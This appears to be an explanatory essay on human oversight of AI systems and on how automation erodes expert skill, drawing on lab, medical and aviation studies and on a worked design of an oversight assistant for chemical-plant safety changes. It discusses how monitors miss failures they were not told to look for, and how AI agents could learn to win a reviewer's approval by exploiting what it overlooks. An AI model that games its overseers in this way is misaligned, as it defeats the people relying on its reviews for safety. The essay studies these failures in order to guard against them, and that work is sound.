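The objection also affects how to read the models' scores. If the recorded preferences are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 87%, because it would be marked wrong on every pair the experts got wrong. Goldberg could not have found that some models outperformed his clinicians if he had compared the models only with other clinicians' judgments. Errors in the recorded preferences are unlikely to explain a score near 50%, though, because a model that was usually right would still agree with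 the experts well over half of the time, unless the experts were themselves little better than chance.

Filtering also makes rare failures harder to study. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs where an expert saw a large, clear difference, which makes sense for a test that needs a dependable answer. But experts may be unsure about an unusual proposal with a hidden flaw, or one that looks odd and turns out to matter, so the filter would tend to remove it.

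Judging proposals by a later outcome instead of by opinion helps only if the outcome measures the quality of the research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) judged research by how quickly papers gathered citations. Leading models predicted this badly, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research. A safety project can attract many citations because its topic is popular, or few because it shows that a promising method fails.

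A tester can insert a flaw in method, such as an unfair comparison, into a proposal and know that it is a flaw whatever the experts think. Ho and colleagues did this as one of several checks on their main result, and concluded that the models' tendency to approve was a real weakness and not a quirk of the reviewers' labels. No one can create a similar test of whether a project will make future AI systems safer, so that part of the judgment still depends on people who may all be mistaken.

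## People overseeing AI in a biology laboratory and in colonoscopy

An AI system that learns by watching experts depends on the experts having good judgment and keeping it. Safety researchers who judge proposals rarely find out whether they were right. Judgments made in a biology laboratory or a colonoscopy clinic are easier to check, and AI systems already do part of the work in both places.

### Checking agents' work on fruit flies

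*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept. The team sets a task, lets the agent run, then examines its results and logs.

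In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast they moved when the light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group.

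Suppose three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second, so their average speed is 10. An agent that uses only the second fly also gets 10, but it would have been off by 40% if it had used either of the others. If the team had checked only the answer, a recording would show experts approving faulty work.

In another task, the agent had to decide, for each moment, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a graph of the front left and front right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo explained this to the fieldworkers in conversation, and a silent recording would not have captured his explanation.

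Ryo's check can't catch everything. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. Ryo knew about this problem, so he knew to check for it separately.

Passi and Singh use the laboratory to illustrate three ways of overseeing an agent:

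| Practice | Example from the laboratory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing afterwards | Finding that one fly stood for the group | The logs are long and scattered |
| Monitoring live | Checking that the legs alternate | The agent may act faster than a person can follow |
| Steering beforehand | Deciding how much of the method to put in the instructions | Too little detail leaves the agent guessing, and too much leaves the person doing the work |

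The leg graph shows what a useful live check might look like, although this team did not watch its agents continuously. Auditing can also take longer than expected. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

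According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the person can see and interpret its steps as well as its answer.
- **Control:** the person can limit or direct what it does, for example by requiring an average for each fly.
- **Intervention:** the person can stop or correct it before an error spreads.

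They argue that companies too often provide the last component without the first two, but a pause button doesn't help a scientist who can't tell when to press it.

The episodes show that these researchers had judgment worth learning, but Passi and Singh do not count the errors the team caught or missed. The team's job was also to test agents, so its members probably read the logs more carefully than a busy scientist would. Passi and Singh expect very reliable agents to be harder to oversee in some ways, because people become complacent when a system is usually right.

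### Why people miss rare targets

Experiments on visual search give another reason to expect missed errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

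One explanation is that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Another is that they get used to answering "no target" and press the key too quickly. In some experiments, people caught many of these slips when they could correct their last answer. Hasty key presses are less likely to explain misses by professionals who examine each case at length.

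In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested a hospital's 14 breast radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms (breast X-rays) with known diagnoses into the radiologists' workload. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of cases. No radiologist reported noticing the added mammograms. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting.

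| | Normal work (about 1% cancer) | Test session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in normal work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists therefore had the skill to recognise these cancers but did not always use it.

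The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists in the test session knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers. The researchers could not have removed this difference, because radiologists in a clinic would have become suspicious at once if half the women had cancer.

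Even rarer targets may be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Dangerous faults are even rarer in the pump inspector's work, at one in 10,000. She is a trained expert and the players may not have been, but suppose she also caught only 27%. Of the 5.5 faults expected in five years, she would catch about 1.5 and miss four. The recording would then show her missing more dangerous faults than she caught. It would also understate what she knows, since she might recognise most of those faults in a session where half the pumps were faulty.

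### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make this problem worse by weakening the skill itself. In *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), she considered factories and power plants where machines had taken over routine control. Designers often consider operators unreliable and try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

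Bainbridge gives several reasons why people will do this badly:

- An operator who takes over probably faces an unusual problem, so she needs more skill than average. But physical skills fade without practice, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it.
- She also needs a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to.
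- Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.
- If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

Suppose an AI system clears 49 of every 50 pumps and leaves the inspector the one it rates most doubtful. She examines 220 pumps a year instead of 11,000. A recording of her work would contain more of the tough cases that Hoffman found productive. But she would hear far fewer ordinary pumps, and she might lose her sense of what a sound pump is like.

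Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) makes a similar argument about office work. Many people now supervise work they could not do themselves, and AI may remove the junior jobs where people used to learn to judge it. The paper describes the early economic data as "somewhat cloudy", so this is a plausible risk but not yet an established trend.

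### Colonoscopy before and after AI in Poland

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, to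 allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less attentively without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping.

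Both detection rates in the last two rows are below the rate before AI arrived, but someone who saw only those rows would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If the doctors did lose skill, some earlier trials of such systems may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

However, the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned some clinics to receive AI and others to continue without it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible:

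- **Workload:** Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
- **Patients:** The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, as well as on how many the doctors find. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, which limits how well any adjustment can work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.
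- **A few doctors:** The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the smaller fall could be chance. Most of the overall change therefore came from a handful of people.

The study provides no evidence that doctors became worse at finding the most dangerous growths, which are rare. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after AI was introduced, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss of skill.

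### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

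| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. When they then worked without it, they were not clearly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage.

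This is reassuring, but it doesn't overturn the Polish result. The statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest growths, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding only those.

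Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on AI may therefore weaken doctors' unaided performance only while they keep using it.

A Japanese study counts somewhat against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at a hospital with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so assisted and unassisted work continued side by side, as in Poland. Detection did not decline in 2,356 unassisted examinations. But doctors may have improved with experience, which could hide some loss of skill. Together, the studies show that loss of skill is possible, but not that it is a usual result of working with AI.

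### Keeping skills in use

As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Much of the evidence on whether practice preserves skill comes from airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

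Recognising a failed instrument is much closer to oversight than holding an aircraft steady. If the result applies more widely, the pump inspector needs to practise diagnosing faults as well as handling pumps. But the result comes from only 16 pilots, and physical skill may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that their precision varied with their level of practice and training. It compared pilots by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes. Such groups can differ in other ways, so the study does not show how much extra practice would help.

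Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off and that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. They consider some loss of skill acceptable if doctors use the attention they save for other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel lining, and can still manage when the AI fails. The Polish team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

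After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If they did lose skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better if someone told the doctors what they had missed, which does not happen on an ordinary day without AI. Prompt feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning reliable intuition.

A simulator can give feedback and present rare cases as often as a trainer likes, as in the sepsis simulations for doctors and nurses. It may also counter the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues note that, in laboratory experiments, a burst of frequent targets just before a search for rare ones can change how people perform. This has yet to be tested in a clinic.

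Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. She recommended teaching operators general strategies for such cases and giving them practice in solving problems with the information they have. To prepare for a fault that nobody has seen, the pump inspector can only practise investigating a pump that seems wrong.

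## Building and testing an assistant for oversight

An employer could combine the methods from the earlier cases in one system. Suppose a chemical company makes 10,000 changes a year to its plants' safety controls, which are the sensors, alarms and automatic shutdowns that stop a fault from becoming an accident. Engineers propose some of the changes and AI agents propose the rest. Senior engineers review every change, and the company wants an assistant to help them find the one in 10,000 that is dangerous.

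One of its reactors heats up as two chemicals combine. If the temperature rises too far, a control called a trip cuts off the supply of one chemical. Brief flickers in the sensor sometimes set off the trip and stop production unnecessarily, so an AI agent proposes making the trip wait ten seconds before acting. A senior reviewer rejects the change.

US plants already keep many of the documents that such an assistant would need. A regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance company, requires the plants it covers to address the technical basis and safety effects of a change before making it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, summarises its rules in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)*. These rules require employers to investigate every incident that caused or could have caused a major accident, and to have written information on the hazards of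 the chemicals, the technology and the equipment.

### Recordings and interviews

The assistant is a language model, so the company gives it these documents first. The company then records routine reviews, including which files each reviewer opens, what she writes and what she decides. The recordings show what the documents leave out, such as what an ordinary change looks like and which checks reviewers make that no rule requires. But five years of recordings would contain only about five dangerous changes, and the ten-second delay was rejected with no reason recorded.

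Interviews about real incidents and near misses can supply the reason for a reviewer's judgment. An interviewer using the critical decision method asks the reviewer about a cooling pump failure six years ago. She remembers that the reactor went from normal to dangerous in eight seconds, so a trip with a ten-second delay would have acted too late. The recordings began after that incident, so they don't include it.

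Her account may still misdescribe her own method, and it covers only incidents that have already happened.

### Constructed cases

The rejection fits at least three explanations. The reviewer may distrust AI agents, she may reject any delay over five seconds, or she may compare the delay with the time the equipment takes to become dangerous. The company can distinguish between these explanations by asking her about hypothetical changes.

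| Proposed change | If she distrusts AI agents | If she rejects delays over 5 seconds | If she compares the delay with the time to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent proposes a 10-second delay on a reactor that overheats in 8 seconds (the real case) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Engineer proposes the same change | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Engineer proposes a 10-second delay on a tank that takes 20 minutes to overflow | Approve | Reject | Approve |
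| Engineer proposes a 3-second delay on a reactor that overheats in 2 seconds | Approve | Approve | Reject |

Her answers to the three constructed cases would show which explanation fits. This matters because an assistant that had learned the five-second limit would agree with her about the real case but, in the last row, approve a delay that lets the smaller reactor overheat.

These expert queries, unlike DAgger's, target the cases on which the explanations disagree. Each reviewer should answer alone before discussing the cases with colleagues, so that the company can see where the reviewers differ and then record their reasons.

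### Outcome labels

Constructed cases show what the reviewers would do, but the reviewers may all be wrong. For example, if deposits in the pipes have cut the reactor's time to danger from eight seconds to four, reviewers who still assume it is eight might all approve a six-second delay. Outcome labels can expose a mistake that all the reviewers share.

Good labels are hard to get here. A change that a reviewer rejects never goes into service, so nobody finds out whether it was dangerous unless the company tries it in a simulator. One that she wrongly approves can look harmless for years, because a safety control isn't needed until something else fails.

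Suppose a change accidentally disables a trip that the plant needs once in ten years on average. The plant has a chance of e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%, of not needing the trip in a given year. A company that labelled a change "safe" after a year without an accident would therefore mislabel about nine in ten such changes. It would do better to test the trip soon after each change.

### Rules for passing a case to a person

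With these materials, the assistant can clear some changes and raise an alarm about others. The company also needs fixed rules for when a person must decide. In this example, the assistant passes on a change if any of these is true:

- The change disables, delays or weakens a trip.
- Documents needed to judge it are missing or contradict each other.
- Two explanations that fit the reviewers' past decisions give different answers.
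- The equipment or the type of change is unlike anything in the records.
- A random draw selects it.

The first rule applies no matter how safe the assistant thinks the change is, because it may estimate the risk poorly. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading language models 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The models often described the hazards plausibly but were bad at assigning the official risk level. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

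Random checks catch common mistakes but rarely catch disastrous ones. Even if the assistant cleared every dangerous change, checking a random 5% of all changes would find a dangerous one only about once in 20 years.

Some companies let another AI system make such decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI feature in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies certain actions by a coding agent. This spares people frequent interruptions, but if the reviewing agent wrongly allowed a safety trip to be disabled, someone could die before anybody noticed the mistake.

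A simpler rule is to give people the cases where the AI system has low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by an AI model, some of them inaccurate. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

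The rule worked because the checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Always choosing correctly between one model and a group of people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

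### What help does to human judgment

When a case reaches a person, the company has to decide what the assistant should show her. Jain and colleagues compared several displays on the low-confidence sentences. Showing search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI checker was right and did not lower it where the checker was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further where the checker was right, but significantly lowered it where the checker was wrong. With the evidence alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

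When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. The full display, with the verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate than they were without help.

In a later study with the same lead author, Shi and colleagues tried two other kinds of help with 416 online raters. In one, a model suggested three possible answers. In the other, a model split the question into steps and filled in the steps it was confident about.

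| Share that people judged correctly | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got wrong (three suggestions) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions the model got wrong (steps) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans (three suggestions) | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe agent plans (steps) | 89.7% | 84.9% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors but did better on the questions it got right, so their average accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with suggestions and 64.5% with steps. Measuring only the average would have hidden the drop in corrections. The study did not establish that the help caused people to correct fewer errors, and its raters were not specialists, so senior engineers might be better at resisting a wrong suggestion.

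The order of work may also matter. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models a hazard analysis in which an engineer alone would find 85% of the problems and an AI system alone 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI system's list, they together find only 68%, because the list narrows what she looks for. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI system what she missed, they find 90%.

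These figures come from Siddique's illustrative values, not from measurements. The 68% is also based on the assumption that managers cut the engineer's time by 40%, but without that cut it would rise only to 70%. The experiments make the direction believable, so the reviewer in the invented company writes down her own judgment first, then sees the assistant's evidence and finally its verdict.

### Testing with seeded failures

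The company can measure how many dangerous changes the assistant misses by planting known faults, called seeded failures, among the changes it reviews and removing them before anyone installs them. Suppose the seeded failures are changes that accidentally disable a trip. If the assistant misses 5% of these, its chance of catching all of n seeded failures is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 5.1% for 58 failures and 4.8% for 59. Catching all 59 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 5% of failures of this kind.

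| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded failures needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A good assistant can easily fail such a test. One that misses only 1% of these failures has a 55% chance of catching all 59. The company could instead use 93 seeded failures and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence and raises this assistant's chance of passing to 76%. The company has to choose between the two tests before it sees any results.

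The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If the company seeds the same mistake 59 times and changes only the name of the valve, it has run little more than one test. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, found no errors among 178 claims by an AI code-review system in a test on eight cases. He did not use the usual formula to put a limit on the true error rate, because it requires independent trials and complete checking.

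The reviewers need testing too, since they make the final decision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the available checks. They fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second check.

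The participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Seeding failures regularly and giving quick feedback might similarly keep the engineers alert and reduce the low-prevalence effect. The numbers are small, though, and any benefit seems to have faded quickly.

### False alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 changes is dangerous, and the assistant catches 95% of dangerous changes and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Among 10,000 changes, it will raise on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

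| Safe changes flagged | False alarms per 10,000 changes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of a miss. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of an alarm, which they used in designing OpenAI's code reviewer:

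> value = (chance it is real × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is false × harm of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking an alarm takes two hours and that a false alarm wastes another hour. If a real alarm prevents an accident and saves 10,000 hours of work, checking an alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real saves about 91 hours on average. If a real alarm instead prevents a software bug that would take 20 hours to fix, checking the same alarm loses almost three hours on average.

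OpenAI accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that is often wrong. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. The chemical company should accept many more false alarms than OpenAI did.

But the formula assumes that an engineer checks the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, which is unlikely after 99 false ones. The company could run a simulation after each alarm and show her only the alarms that the simulation does not rule out. If this removed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about one in 12 of the alarms she saw would be real.

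### Kinds of failure that nobody seeded

The 95% confidence from passing the test with 59 disabled trips applies only to failures like the ones in the test. Passing is little evidence about other kinds of failure, including any that nobody thought of.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) shows how sharply performance can vary between kinds of error. Claude found five textbook programming errors every time. Zietsman then gave four AI reviewers programs that broke field-specific conventions, without telling them the conventions, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

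One program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude approved it in all five runs and presented the swapped figures as the official rule, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. None of the four reviewers caught a violation of a medical coding rule. The tests were small and Zietsman chose the bugs to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such errors occur.

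In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a monitor likewise caught every scripted case of the kinds of cheating its instructions described, but no cases of a kind the instructions left out.

The company can get some evidence about how the assistant handles unfamiliar failures by keeping some kinds of failure entirely out of the assistant's documents, interviews and constructed cases, then using them in the final test. People who did not build the assistant should invent these kinds. Each kind counts as roughly one trial, so to show with 95% confidence that the assistant would miss fewer than 5% of new kinds, the company would need to test it on 59 kinds without a miss. Those kinds would also have to resemble the ones that will occur in practice, which nobody can check in advance.

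The company can use the same failures to test what watching the reviewers added. It builds one version of the assistant from the documents alone and another from the documents and the recordings, then gives both the same test. Only failures that one version catches and the other misses help show which is better. As Kwon points out for his own comparison, five wins and no losses give a P value of 0.0625, so even if one version wins every such case, there must be at least six for the result to pass the usual threshold. Further versions could add the interviews, the constructed cases and the outcome labels one at a time.

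### Asking people to judge what a model has learned

Another way to prepare for unfamiliar cases is to have the assistant state what it has learned, then ask people whether that makes sense. Beth Barnes describes a version of this in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which draws on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI.

Her example is a model that learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with a white lower half shows a husky" fit these photographs equally well. A person knows that the first statement is far more plausible, and only the first still works when a husky stands on grass.

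Imitative generalisation searches for the statement with the highest score:

> score = log(how plausible people find the statement) + the sum, over all past cases, of log(how probable people would consider the known answer if the statement were true)

People cannot judge every possible statement, so models learn to predict their judgments during the search. People then use the selected statement to judge a sample of new cases, and a model learns from those answers to judge the rest.

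In the chemical plant, "reject changes from AI agents" and "reject delays longer than the time to danger" might explain the recorded decisions equally well. If engineers find the second statement 100 times as plausible, it is the preferred explanation.

Experts' sense of what is plausible can also mislead them, as knowledge of adult medicine would have done with the newborns' signs of infection. Enough evidence can overcome odds of 100 to 1 against a correct but surprising statement. If each relevant case is twice as probable when the statement is true as when it is false, seven cases are enough, because 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. But if the failure is rare, the company may never see seven cases.

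The method also only works for knowledge that can be put into a statement people understand. Barnes considers this a central difficulty, since words may be a poor substitute for showing someone many examples. She suggests adding diagrams, or a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but describes the whole idea as more of a research proposal than a finished method.

### The dispute over oversight assistants

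Supporters of oversight assistants argue that they can use computing power to improve human overseers' understanding. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes work at the research organisation Transluce on training specialised agents to find situations that make an AI system fail. One of Transluce's tools turns a vague description of bad behaviour into concrete criteria.

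The argument is most convincing where a failure is hard to find but easy to confirm. An assistant could simulate 100,000 emergencies overnight and discover one in which the delayed trip lets the reactor overheat. An engineer could check that emergency in a few minutes and learn something about the plant that nobody knew before. With more computing power, the assistant could search more widely without taking more of the experts' time.

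Critics argue that tacit understanding gets lost when judgment passes through assistants. A senior engineer may sense that the night crew will bypass an awkward alarm, although she has never put this into words. If assistants divide her review into 20 questions and summarise the answers, the summary can contain nothing that would make her think of the night crew, even if every answer is correct.

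One reply is that an assistant can be safe without sharing her understanding, as long as it avoids serious mistakes and passes unfamiliar cases to her. The disagreement is then about how often a dangerous change looks ordinary to the assistant. If this is rare, the rules for passing on cases will catch most of what the assistant doesn't understand, but if it is common, the assistant will clear dangerous changes without warning, as Claude did with the fuel reserves.

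The AI agents proposing changes could also learn what the assistant overlooks, especially if the company trains them to win the assistant's approval. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, but they say there is no clean way to measure it directly. As a rough check, they compare how often code authors make a change after the reviewer comments. They did so after 53% of comments on human code and 46% of those on AI code, and the team saw no sign that oversight was weakening. The chemical company could reduce the risk by never training its agents on the assistant's verdicts.

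The company could also test the supporters' main claim. It would randomly assign engineers to review the same unfamiliar changes with or without the assistant, then ask them all to predict how the plant would behave in particular emergencies. A simulator would provide the correct answers. If the assistant gives engineers real understanding, those who used it should predict better even in emergencies it never mentioned. If they do better only where it gave them the answer, they have learned to repeat its conclusions.
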